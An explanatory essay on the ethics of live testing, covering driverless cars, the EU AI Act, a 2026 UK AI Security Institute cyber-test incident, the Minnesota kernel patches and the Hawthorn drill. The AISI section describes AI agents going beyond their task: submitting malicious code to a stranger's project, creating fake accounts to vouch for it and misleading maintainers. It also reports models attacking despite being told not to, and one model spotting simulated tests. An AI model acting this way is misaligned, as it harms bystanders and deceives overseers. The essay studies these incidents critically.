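If driverless cars did a tenth of all driving and halved the death rate on those miles, each year of delay would mean about 1,800 more deaths (36,560 annual road deaths × 0.1 × 0.5). In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared releasing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the futures they modelled, early release saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands more, partly because the cars improved with experience.

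This argument deserves more weight for cars than for most chatbot features, because driverless cars are meant to prevent crashes that already kill many people. It also helps address the problem of consent, since a pedestrian who is exposed to a very small risk from test cars now and walks on safer streets later may face less risk overall with the tests than without them.

But it applies to cars that are already safer than human drivers, and a company in the middle of testing doesn't know whether its cars are. American drivers kill about 1.1 people per 100 million miles. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026), test cars drove more than nine million miles in the state in the year to November 2025. At the human rate, one would expect about 0.1 deaths over that distance, so a year without any would prove very little. If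 *r* is the human death rate per mile, the deathless distance needed to be 95% confident that the cars are no more deadly is

miles needed ≈ 3 / r ≈ 270 million

At the pace of California's tests, it would take about 30 years to show that a driverless car is safer than a human driver. The 100,000 miles a company needs before it can start a commercial service can reveal glaring faults, but they are too few to show this.

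Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. In a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, researchers at Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, reported 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo employees chose the comparison, but the paper was peer-reviewed, and companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of it. For Waymo, at least, good evidence now supports the argument from delay. Still, in January 2026 one of its cars hit a student in Santa Monica, who reported minor injuries, and both the NTSB and NHTSA opened investigations.

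Even if Uber's cars had eventually become safer than human drivers, that would not have excused its careless testing. A second person in the car and working emergency brakes would have made testing more expensive, but would hardly have delayed driverless cars by a year. Careless testing also causes delay. Uber lost nine months after its crash in Tempe, and Cruise never recovered from its crash in San Francisco, while Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand.

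### The EU's rules on testing in the real world

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies several of these ideas to AI in general. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development until a product goes on the market, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, so a company can't avoid the act by calling a trial on the public "research".

Article 60 sets conditions for such trials when they test AI systems that the act lists as high-risk and take place outside an official regulatory sandbox. The company must get a national authority to approve its test plan, though in most countries the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. The company must also register the test and finish it within six months, or within a year if it explains why it needs longer. Qualified people must oversee the test. If there is a serious incident, the company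 must report it and then fix the problem, or else suspend or end the test.

Participants have to give informed consent. Under Article 61, the company must first tell them what the test is for, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause and how to have the system's decisions reversed. They can leave at any time, without giving a reason or suffering for it, and ask the company to delete their data. Law enforcement tests are exempt where asking for consent would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm the people involved.

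The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the AI system's decisions. This rule is sensible for software that sorts job applications, because an employer can reconsider a wrongly rejected candidate, but nobody can reverse a collision. The company is liable for any damage under existing EU and national law, but Article 60 does not require it to carry insurance, so in that respect California protects victims better.

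Article 60's consent rule covers only tests of AI systems on the act's high-risk list, which includes those used in hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. The list does not include cars, which the act leaves largely to separate EU vehicle safety laws. It does not include ordinary chatbots either, so a company could probably test something like ChatGPT's safety router without asking anyone's consent under Article 60. The research exemption would not cover such a test, but the act has no consent rule that applies to it.

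Articles 60 and 61 apply from 2 August 2026 under the act's original timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter. It also proposed making real-world testing easier for products such as cars.

Even where Article 60 applies, it requires consent only from "subjects", whom the act defines as people who participate in the test. A bystander, such as a stranger whom an AI agent contacts online, has no right to be asked and may have to sue to recover any loss.

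## The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test and the strangers it reached

For four days in July 2026, AI agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing acted against real people on the open internet. Like Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, these people were bystanders, though they suffered far less harm. As a public body with no product to sell, the institute had no commercial reason to cut corners, but it still left strangers to deal with what its agents did.

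### What the institute was testing

The institute wanted to know how well the newest AI models can carry out cyberattacks, so that governments can prepare before criminals have similar tools. It tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges, where an agent works alone on a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an older one.

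To make the test realistic, the institute gave the agents access to the open internet, which a human attacker would have. It also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
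| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these actions were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which wrongly concluded that a stranger's open-source project was connected to its challenge. Anyone can propose changes to an open-source project, but a maintainer decides which to accept. The agent proposed a change that contained malicious code, then invented people to vouch for it and sent misleading messages to real people. If the maintainer had accepted the change, the code could have reached everyone who installed the next version.

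On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems. They stopped all the runs within an hour, but the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July.

The challenge was hard, and in some runs the institute had mistakenly given agents instructions that made them think no permitted solution existed. This mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents with the right instructions misbehaved too. The institute had not told any of the agents to leave outsiders alone.

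### The people on the other end

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, had applied for more than 20 internships that summer without success. He went to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to find projects he could improve and show to employers. There he noticed the malicious change and posted a public warning. Two accounts that the agent had created replied with detailed arguments that he was wrong. Demir told Reuters, in an interview carried by Carrier Management, that their replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone".

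Demir ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude to help him check it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The results confirmed his suspicion, and the maintainer refused the change for security reasons. Demir believed he had caught a human hacker until the institute contacted him.

Demir took a risk by checking the code. According to the institute's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where a suspicious outsider tried the code. That outsider was apparently Demir. Someone less careful might have opened the file on an ordinary computer and given the agent access to their documents and passwords.

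The agent had sent deceptive emails to the maintainer and another developer. Less is known about the maintainer's side, because Reuters could not reach him or her. GitHub suspended the false accounts and worked with the institute to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with.

The institute found no evidence of "any resulting real-world harm", though it acknowledged that some actions had limited effects. This seems right if harm means a damaged system or stolen data. But a student looking for work spent part of a week defending himself against people who did not exist, on a site where employers might see the argument. The test placed a burden on him and the maintainer, though a fairly small one.

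### Unpaid vigilance as the last safeguard

The institute admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". That vigilance came from people outside the institute. Its staff weren't watching the agents in real time, so for three days only the targets were in a position to stop the attack.

The institute had protected its own systems better. It ran the agents on virtual machines isolated from its other systems, and it reported that no agent tried to break out or attack those systems. It already had detailed controls on internet access in every kind of evaluation except the cyber tests, which used agents with the most dangerous skills.

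The institute's agent used up some of the limited time that volunteer maintainers have for reviewing code. Maintainers have to check strangers' code whether or not the institute runs tests, because criminals also try to slip malicious changes into open-source projects, and a maintainer who can't spot those changes already has a problem. But when a maintainer prevents harm by catching a bad change from a test, that review doesn't count as a safety feature of the test.

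Luck played a part too. Demir found the change only because he was looking for something to put on his résumé. Suppose a maintainer refuses nine in ten malicious changes of this quality, and a passing stranger raises the alarm about half of the rest in time. Then 5% get through. Over 20 such attempts,

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

These figures are invented, but they illustrate why one lucky escape is weak evidence that volunteers can protect the public from such tests.

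In its report, the institute advised organisations to improve their basic security and be careful with code from outside. The advice is good, but the institute's own agent had just attacked an outside project. Like telling ChatGPT users to double-check the answers, the advice leaves the people exposed to a risk to guard against it.

### Why the internet stayed on

The institute had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models. It admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This is an easy mistake to make, because nobody has to do anything new to make it. If *q* is the chance that an agent acts against outsiders in a single run, then over *n* runs

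chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If an older model misbehaved in one run in 10,000, the institute could have carried out 122 runs with about a 1% chance of an incident. If the model misbehaved in one run in 100, the chance would have been 71%. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five, which made an incident practically certain.

The agents needed internet access partly to download tools. The institute could have met that need with a short list of permitted sites, or by downloading the tools itself beforehand. It also wanted to give the agents the same resources as a human attacker, but the data they had to find was on a simulated network, so the solution didn't involve any stranger's project.

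Willison was surprised that the agents had unrestricted internet access but, given that access and the missing filters, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". Some of that judgment is hindsight, but there had been a warning days earlier, when a group of OpenAI models under test got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for researchers. Australia's cyber security agency was already urging caution because of that case, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026).

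After its own incident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, reassessed how it designs them and begun to resume most of its work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

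### What the institute learned without strangers

The institute described the incident as the first time it had seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It published an embarrassing report within a week, which helped give other testers and governments a useful warning. But the institute later learned much more about the same behaviour without exposing anyone to it.

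In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation. An agent on a long task keeps a summary of its progress. The researchers took the Mythos 5 agent's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with other software imitating the internet's responses.

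Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. It often justified its attacks with bad arguments that the maintainer was part of the simulation. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the other six models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would do real harm.

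A model may behave differently in a simulation if it realises that nothing is real. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. They think Opus 5.5 may have done better than the other models partly because it suspected that its conduct was being tested. The replay also depended on records from the live incident. Still, the institute has since built 100 other simulated scenarios, and it used simulations to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release without taking up any maintainer's time. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

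### The University of Minnesota's flawed patches

Researchers had deliberately done something similar to open-source maintainers before. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent small changes, or patches, to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The patches appeared to fix minor bugs but also introduced security flaws. Wu and Lu used false names because they wanted to find out whether a malicious contributor could get such flaws past the reviewers.

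The researchers kept each flawed patch under five lines to save the maintainers' time. They planned to point out the flaw as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, and to supply a correct one instead. None of the flawed patches became part of the kernel.

Wu and Lu did not apply to the university's ethics board beforehand because they did not consider the study research on people. After others raised concerns, the board agreed with them, reasoning that Wu and Lu were studying a process for reviewing patches and not the individuals who carried it out. That distinction is strange because the process consists of people reading emails. Like Cornell's decision about Facebook's mood experiment, the board's decision left the people affected without any protection.

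In April 2021 another member of Lu's research group sent the kernel's maintainers some poor patches, which he said came from a new tool for finding bugs. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, suspected another experiment and banned contributions from the entire university. Lu, Wu and their colleague apologised, and Lu and Wu withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted. They said they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have watched for bad patches. They could have asked a few of the project's leaders without telling the other reviewers.

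The experiment itself took little of anyone's time, but kernel developers then lost trust in the university and spent much more time rechecking 435 of its earlier contributions, nearly all of them made in good faith. They found 349 correct and 39 in need of repair. As on Reddit, people who learned that some contributions were deceptive had to doubt the honest ones too.

### How much intent matters

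Wu and Lu meant to deceive maintainers, while the institute did not intend its agents to contact anyone. A maintainer who spends an hour on a worthless patch loses that hour whatever the intent. Intent probably affects how the maintainer feels about it, since most people resent being used more than being unlucky. Kroah-Hartman wrote that his community did not appreciate "being experimented on".

But good intentions did not make the institute's test safer. A deliberate deception can put people at less risk than an unnoticed accident if those running it have a plan to stop it. Wu and Lu knew exactly what they had sent, to whom, and what they would do if someone approved it. The institute didn't know its agent was writing to anyone, so nobody was ready to warn the maintainer if they said yes.

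The institute was also partly responsible for the July incident, because it deliberately gave agents with hacking skills an open connection and removed their filters. It chose to take that risk, though it did not choose who would be harmed. That is less blameworthy than deceiving someone on purpose, and it would be harsh to ban the institute from GitHub as Kroah-Hartman banned the university. Intent helps in deciding how severely to punish a tester, but it is a poor guide to what the tester should do for the person whose time it took.

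Ethics review is also badly suited to accidents like this one. Researchers who plan to deceive people can see that they have human subjects, even if Wu and Lu did not. A cyber test officially has no participants, so an ethics board would have no obvious reason to review it.

### Other strangers, and how long they waited

In four similar incidents in 2026, Claude gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cyber tests built by one of Anthropic's partners. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and reported them on 30 July. The search missed the fourth, from January, which staff discovered in August.

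Those were clearly tests, as were the cases at the institute and Hugging Face. In October Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, this time from Claude's ordinary work inside the company as well as from evaluations. In one case, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police system marked it as spam. An OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

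| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's cyber test | 25–28 July | The institute published its report on 4 August |
| Anthropic's missed incident | January | More than six months later |
| Medicare portal | June | September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | About two months later |

A false tip affects the detective who reads it in much the same way whether it came from a test or from ordinary work, but one can demand more of the company if it came from a test. Staff who use an agent for ordinary work often need it to visit real websites, so some risk to outsiders is hard to avoid. In a cyber test, the target is a simulation, so the testers can usually keep the agent away from strangers without losing much. They also have more reason to expect trouble, because they have usually removed safeguards on purpose and are looking for dangerous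 behaviour.

### What testers owe bystanders

Demir and the maintainer, like Herzberg, could not refuse a test they knew nothing about, and a better consent form would not have helped them. A tester can keep its agents away from strangers and, when that fails, do its best to repair any harm.

Preventing contact with outsiders has to come first, and it can't depend on the agent's good behaviour. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite a plain instruction not to, so telling agents to leave outsiders alone would help but would not be enough. *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026 by Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access, limiting the agent's permissions, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. The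 UK institute now takes the same view, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

A stranger whom an agent has reached needs to be told quickly, even if the tester does not yet know everything that happened. Demir had run hostile code and needed to know who might have had access to his system. An organisation may also have legal duties. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* explains that under Australia's Privacy Act, an organisation that suspects a serious data breach must assess it promptly. It can hardly do that without information from whoever ran the agent.

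Most of the long delays in the table arose at least partly because the companies were slow to notice what their agents had done. If the duty to tell people began only on discovery, testers who never looked for incidents would never have to tell anyone. So the duty has to include keeping good records and checking them soon after each test. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to find out now whether their logs would let them reconstruct an agent's instructions and its contacts with outsiders. It adds that many organisations may have nothing like the institute's process for notifying third parties.

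The tester should also clean up, as the institute did with GitHub, by removing harmful code and false accounts and telling anyone who might have relied on them. It should do this carefully, because deleting everything can also remove evidence that the victim wants to keep. Demir had joined GitHub to build a public record for employers, and the exchange in which he caught the agent was probably the best part of it. Reuters had to rely partly on archived messages to confirm his story. The institute could give people in his position a copy of the exchange and a letter explaining what they did.

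The institute's public report contains no apology to Demir or the maintainer and no offer of money, and neither comes up in Demir's interview. The institute declined to comment further when Reuters asked about the case. It may have apologised privately when it contacted Demir and the maintainer.

The sums would be small. If Demir and the maintainer spent 20 hours between them on the false accounts and the malicious code, the institute would owe them £1,000 at £50 an hour. Companies routinely pay outsiders who report security flaws, and Demir did much the same work unpaid. He could in theory bring a claim against a British public body from Texas, but it would not be worth doing over a few lost days, so the institute would have to offer payment without waiting for a claim.

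## The Hawthorn Center drill and how harm from a test is paid for

On 21 December 2022, a clerk at the Hawthorn Center, a psychiatric hospital for children near Detroit, announced over the loudspeakers that there were gunmen in the building. It was a drill, but the patients and most of the staff did not know that. The state of Michigan, which ran the hospital, paid $13 million to settle the lawsuits that followed. The drill is one of the few surprise tests whose victims received substantial compensation, though it did not involve AI.

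### What happened at the hospital

On a typical day the hospital had about 50 patients and 200 staff. According to Law&Crime's *Michigan agrees to pay $13 million over active shooter drill*, the first lawsuit alleged that the director, Victoria Petti, told the clerk to sound genuinely afraid and that a second announcement described two men who had fired AR-15 rifles. The clerk's fear was apparently real. ClickOnDetroit's *State pays $13M settlement for unannounced active shooter drill* reported that Robin Wagner, a lawyer for the patients and staff, said the clerk had asked whether this was a good idea, but her supervisors ordered her to go ahead.

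Staff barricaded themselves and the children in rooms without windows. Some texted their families what they thought might be their last messages, and they armed themselves with hot coffee, brushes and combs, according to Michigan Public's *Parents and employees sue after surprise active-shooter drill*. An 11-year-old boy with autism got soap and shampoo to defend himself.

Nobody had told the police about the drill either, and the organisers lost control of it once people in the building called 911. Twenty-two officers from four agencies rushed there with body armour and powerful guns. ClickOnDetroit's *Court approves $13M settlement for unannounced active shooter drill* (2024) reported that some staff and patients had suspected a drill until they saw the police, whose arrival they took as proof that the gunmen were real.

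Two unarmed employees were told to walk through the building as the intruders, and officers who expected a gunfight could have shot someone. Police met them outside, and the two lay on the ground until officers could confirm their story. One of them, Brandon Woodruff, who is Black, said afterwards, "I know I’m the one that almost got killed." A state official wrote in an internal email that the scripted announcement had "racial overtones", according to ClickOnDetroit's *Emails give insight into response after active shooter drill* (2023). ClickOnDetroit's *Gun was visible in employee’s car during ‘active shooter’ drill* (2023) reported that police also searched unlocked cars and found a real gun in an employee's car.

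The lawsuits alleged that some children later harmed themselves, became more aggressive or regressed severely. More than a year after the drill, the father of the boy with the shampoo said his son was still struggling. One employee, whose great-nephew had been wounded in a school shooting in nearby Oxford, had a panic attack.

Petti apologised to staff by email the same afternoon. The state health department's internal investigation found too little evidence that any staff member had broken a rule, although the department said its procedures required organisers to notify local emergency responders. The attorney general's office found no crime, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Michigan AG finds no criminal violations in unannounced active shooter drill* (2023). The safety director who organised the drill kept a job with the state.

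### Whether frightening people prepares them

A hospital has good reason to prepare for an attack, and a surprise drill could show whether staff remember to lock the doors. But the changes Michigan announced afterwards were mostly to how it trains staff and runs drills, and it could have learned without the drill that it shouldn't frighten psychiatric patients.

Most research on shooter drills concerns schools. Blad's *What Schools Should Do—and Avoid—When Planning Active Shooter Drills* (2025) reports that about 95% of American public schools hold them and at least 37 states require them. Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to examine how the drills affect mental health. Their report, *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025), calls the evidence "limited and mixed". Some studies found that people felt better prepared after a drill, while others found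 more fear, especially among students who were already vulnerable.

The National Academies committee found no evidence that simulated violence or deception in drills made students or staff feel better prepared, and it noted that people learn poorly when they are very frightened. Supporters of realistic drills assume that students who have felt the fear of an attack will act better in a real one, an assumption the committee called "erroneous". It recommended that states ban deception and highly realistic simulations in school drills.

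The evidence for this advice is weaker than the advice suggests. No study had directly compared students' reactions to different kinds of drill, so the committee relied largely on research into child development and on agreement among professional bodies. Congress had not asked it whether drills save lives. Still, the danger of terrifying children is fairly obvious, and nobody has shown that doing so has any benefit. Anyone who wants to run a drill like Hawthorn's should have to provide evidence of a benefit first.

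A drill can be a surprise without being deceptive. The US Department of Education accepts drills held without telling participants when, as long as they know one is coming. The committee does not favour such drills, but says organisers who hold them must state clearly that the event is not a real emergency. Hawthorn's clerk could have given staff no warning and still said, when announcing the drill, that it was a drill. The hospital would still have found out whether staff knew what to do, and nobody would have called the police.

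Warning students about a drill doesn't remove all the distress. Some schools rattle classroom doors during a drill to check that teachers have locked them, and this upset some students who knew it would happen. The committee suggests that police officers who need realistic practice get it outside school hours and without students.

Everytown, a group that campaigns for gun control, and researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tried to measure the effect of drills on whole communities. They collected about 28 million social media posts linked to 114 schools in 33 states, covering the 90 days before and after a drill at each school, and used software to label posts that showed signs of distress. After the drills, the share showing stress or anxiety rose 42%, from 28.1% to 39.9%, and the share showing depression rose 39%, from 12.5% to 17.3%. Neither share changed much in a comparison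 sample of about 27 million posts from elsewhere.

The size of these increases is surprising, because many of the posts came from people who only followed a school's Twitter account or lived in its district and may not have known about the drill. The software found stress or anxiety in more than a quarter of the posts from before the drills, so it was probably flagging many posts that showed no real distress. Volunteers from a group working to prevent gun violence supplied the dates of the drills, and their schools may not have been typical. The researchers did not record what kind of drill each school held, so their results can't show whether surprise or realism made the effect worse.

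### The settlement

Six employees and the parents of two patients filed the first lawsuit in April 2023, and others filed four more. Mediation began almost at once. The two sides agreed on $13 million early in 2024, and a judge gave final approval on 4 October, 21 months after the drill. Newsday and WWJ's *Michigan will pay $13 million after shooter drill terrified kids and staff* reported how much people would receive:

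| Recipients | Amount for each person | How the amount was set |
|---|---|---|
| 50 children | About $60,000 | Nearly equal shares |
| 90 staff | More than $50,000 on average | Score on a trauma exam |
| 24 other staff | $6,000 | Fixed sum |

Lawyers received more than $3 million. The original agreement had set aside $4.33 million for legal fees and administration, or about half the amount that went to patients and employees.

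Under the agreement, two doctors from Boston College would examine the staff and report to a special master, an independent official who oversaw the payments. The children would receive roughly equal amounts, so they did not have to compete over who had suffered most, but a child who recovered within a week would get about as much as one who began to self-harm. A legal team would manage the children's money and help with their medical bills, rather than just giving each family a cheque.

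The state did not admit liability. David Horein, the father of the boy with autism, said, "I wish they would come out and say that they were actually wrong", although he thought the size of the payment implied that they were. The state paid the settlement, ultimately with Michigan taxpayers' money, and the people who planned the drill paid nothing. The settlement covered patients and staff, but not relatives who had received farewell messages or police officers who had expected to be shot at.

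Few people harmed in a test have as strong a case as those at Hawthorn. They all knew what had frightened them and when, the hospital had a list of who was there, and the police had filmed their own arrival. Together, their claims were also large enough to interest lawyers. But Michigan law protects state agencies from most negligence claims, which may be why the first lawsuit alleged violations of the state constitution. The department maintained that it had substantial defences, and if it had fought the case for years, the children might have received nothing while they most needed treatment.

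### Lawsuits, insurance and no-fault funds

There are several ways to pay for harm from a test, and they differ mainly in what an injured person has to prove.

| Method | Who pays | What the injured person must prove | Who may get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | The tester, if it loses or settles | Harm, its cause and usually fault | People with small claims, weak evidence or no lawyer |
| Compulsory insurance | The tester's insurer, out of premiums | The same as in a lawsuit | Mostly the same people, though victims of a bankrupt company can still collect |
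| No-fault compensation for research | The research sponsor or its insurer | Harm and its cause | Bystanders, and participants in countries that don't require it |
| Vaccine injury fund | Manufacturers, through a tax that buyers largely bear | Harm, and its cause unless the injury is on an official list | People with brief injuries, or with injuries from vaccines the fund doesn't cover |

Unlike the kind of insurance California requires from driverless car companies, no-fault compensation makes a claim easier to win, because the injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

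CIOMS, an international council of medical science organisations, set a no-fault standard in its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-Related Research Involving Humans* (2016). Sponsors and researchers must give free treatment to participants whom the research harms physically, psychologically or socially, and compensate them for lost wages where appropriate. If a participant dies as a result, their dependants are entitled to compensation. The sponsor must agree to this before the research starts and seek insurance that pays without proof of fault. Researchers may not ask participants to give up these rights.

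Participants still have to show what caused the harm, and the harm must meet three conditions. It must result from something researchers did solely for the research, be something that would not have happened otherwise, and differ in kind or degree from what people could expect in ordinary medical care. The Hawthorn drill was not research, but the harm it did would easily meet comparable conditions, since nobody expects a hospital to make its patients think they are about to die.

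The first test would work poorly for AI services. A company that gives half its users a new chatbot is trying to serve them as well as study them, so it could argue that it did nothing solely for research. A no-fault rule for AI would have to cover any harm that a user would have avoided under the old version, whatever the company's reasons for trying the new one. The third test is easier to adapt. A user who got the kind of mediocre answer chatbots often give would have no claim, but one who stopped taking essential medicine because the new version encouraged it might have one.

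The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki (WMA, 1964, revised 2024) has a much shorter rule, which requires "appropriate compensation and treatment" for participants harmed by research. The rule does not specify who must pay or whether the injured person has to prove fault.

*The Quest for Compensation for Research-Related Injury in the United States* (2021) points out that US research sponsors have no general duty to compensate injured participants. Undark's *For Volunteers Harmed in Clinical Trials, an Imperfect Safety Net* (2023) describes an official advisory group that wanted every institution with federal research money to have a compensation plan. The group wrote that unavoidable injury to a few was "the price society must pay" for research that benefits many. A government task force recommended something similar in 1977. The law article *Recovering from Research* attributes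 the lack of progress partly to the advisory committees, which never made concrete proposals.

The United States has a no-fault fund for people injured by vaccines, so they can be compensated without proving that anyone was at fault. Congress created it in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the business, and paid for it with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. If an injury is on an official list and began within a set time after the vaccination, the fund presumes that the vaccine caused it. Other applicants have to prove the cause. In return, people must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer.

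The law also lets people claim compensation if they caught polio from someone who had taken the oral vaccine, which sets a precedent for compensating bystanders. The CIOMS rules cover only participants, so in an AI test they would not help a bystander like Sinan Can Demir, who spent part of a week dealing with an agent from the UK AI Security Institute. But the vaccine fund generally excludes injuries that last no more than six months, which might have ruled out many of the children at Hawthorn too. COVID-19 vaccines have come under a separate and much less generous scheme with a one-year deadline for claims.

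### Paying people to take part

Researchers often pay all their volunteers for taking part, whether or not anything goes wrong. Compensation for harm is a separate payment that goes only to those who are injured.

CIOMS recommends paying participants for their time and inconvenience, using the local minimum hourly wage as a guide. It says researchers should not pay more for greater risk, because a large sum might persuade people to take part against their better judgement, which CIOMS calls "undue inducement". An ethics board therefore has to consider how the offer would look to an unemployed person or a student as well as to someone with a good salary.

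A volunteer who is short of money might reasonably ask why an ethics board won't let them charge for taking a risk, when divers and miners often earn extra for dangerous work. The best reply is that extra pay for danger would attract mostly poor people to the most dangerous studies, which the Belmont Report's principle of justice warns against. But this reply is convincing only if the sponsor also pays for any injury, because otherwise the volunteer bears the financial risk and gets nothing for it.

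Payment can give someone a reason to agree to a test, but the person still has to agree. The Hawthorn staff were being paid during the drill, but none of them had accepted a job that involved believing they were about to die. CIOMS also warns that employees may agree to things because they fear their superiors, and that people in mental institutions have few options. At Hawthorn, the clerk made the announcement despite having doubts, and the children could not leave.

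### Whether compensation makes harm acceptable

If companies can pay for the harm they do, they may come to see that harm as an ordinary business cost. Caesars could easily have afforded to compensate the gamblers in its slot machine test. A rich company might run a reckless test because it expects to earn more from the test than it will have to pay in compensation.

The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed the general form of this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he asked why we should forbid people to harm others if they are willing to compensate their victims fully. One of his answers was that allowing this would make people afraid. If anyone could break your arm as long as they paid for it, you would worry even if nobody ever did, and nobody would compensate you for the worry. He also pointed out that full compensation only returns victims to where they were, so the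 person who harmed them keeps all the profit. If that person had needed permission, the victim could have bargained for a share.

Both points apply to live tests. After the Hawthorn drill, staff at other hospitals may wonder whether the next alarm is real, and they have no claim against Michigan. A company that tests on its users without asking and pays only those who are injured keeps everything it gains from testing on the others.

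So compensation shouldn't be the only restraint. Rules about consent, deception and vulnerable people should determine whether a test may go ahead, and compensation should cover the harm from tests that are allowed. No payment arranged in advance would have made the Hawthorn drill acceptable, because it deceived sick children for no good reason.

But the fear of licensing harm is a poor reason to refuse compensation, because a company that pays nothing for injuries can already cause them for free. Having to pay gives it a financial reason to prevent them, and an insurer that has to pay will want to see the company's safety plans. If the company must pay without proof of fault, it has this reason even when its mistakes would be hard to prove in court.

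### What a fund for an AI service would cost

Suppose a company tries a new chatbot feature on ten million users, and the feature seriously harms one in 100,000 of them. If the company pays each injured person $60,000, about as much as each child at Hawthorn received, then

people harmed = 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100

total compensation = 100 × $60,000 = $6 million

cost per exposed user = $6 million / 10,000,000 = 60 cents

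This amount is less than the 75-cent tax that pays for vaccine injuries. If lawyers and administrators took the same share as in the original Hawthorn agreement, the total would be about $9 million, or 90 cents per user. A no-fault fund should be cheaper to run than lawsuits, because nobody has to argue about negligence.

The company could instead spend the same $6 million giving each of the ten million users 60 cents for taking the risk. Almost all of the money would go to people who had suffered no harm, and each of the hundred injured people would get 60 cents. Paying users for their time would cost extra. If the test took each user a minute, paying the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour would come to about 12 cents each, or $1.2 million in total.

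Some injuries cost far more than $60,000. If ten of the hundred people needed $1 million each for long-term care, the total would rise to $15.4 million, or $1.54 per user. The company also can't be sure of the injury rate before the test. If one in 10,000 users were injured, at $60,000 each, the fund would need $60 million, or $6 per user. This uncertainty is a good reason to start small. With 100,000 users in the first stage, the company would expect to owe $60,000 at the lower rate and $600,000 at the higher one, and it could stop before it owed more.

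### When nobody can tell whom the test harmed

The calculation assumes the fund can identify the hundred injured people. At Hawthorn that was fairly easy, but a fund for chatbot users would face the same problem of proof as the families suing OpenAI.

If 50 of every million users would have had such a crisis anyway, as in the example of the April 2025 update, ten million users would have 500 ordinary crises and 100 that the feature caused. The chance that the feature harmed any one of those 600 people would again be only 17%.

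The fund could deal with this in several ways. Under the last rule in the table, it pays only people whose chat records meet set criteria, such as a crisis within a week of a dangerous answer. Suppose 80 of the 100 people harmed by the feature meet the criteria, along with 50 of the other 500.

| Rule | People paid | Amount each | Total | Cost per exposed user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only if the test was more likely than not the cause | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
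| Pay everyone in full | 600 | $60,000 | $36 million | $3.60 |
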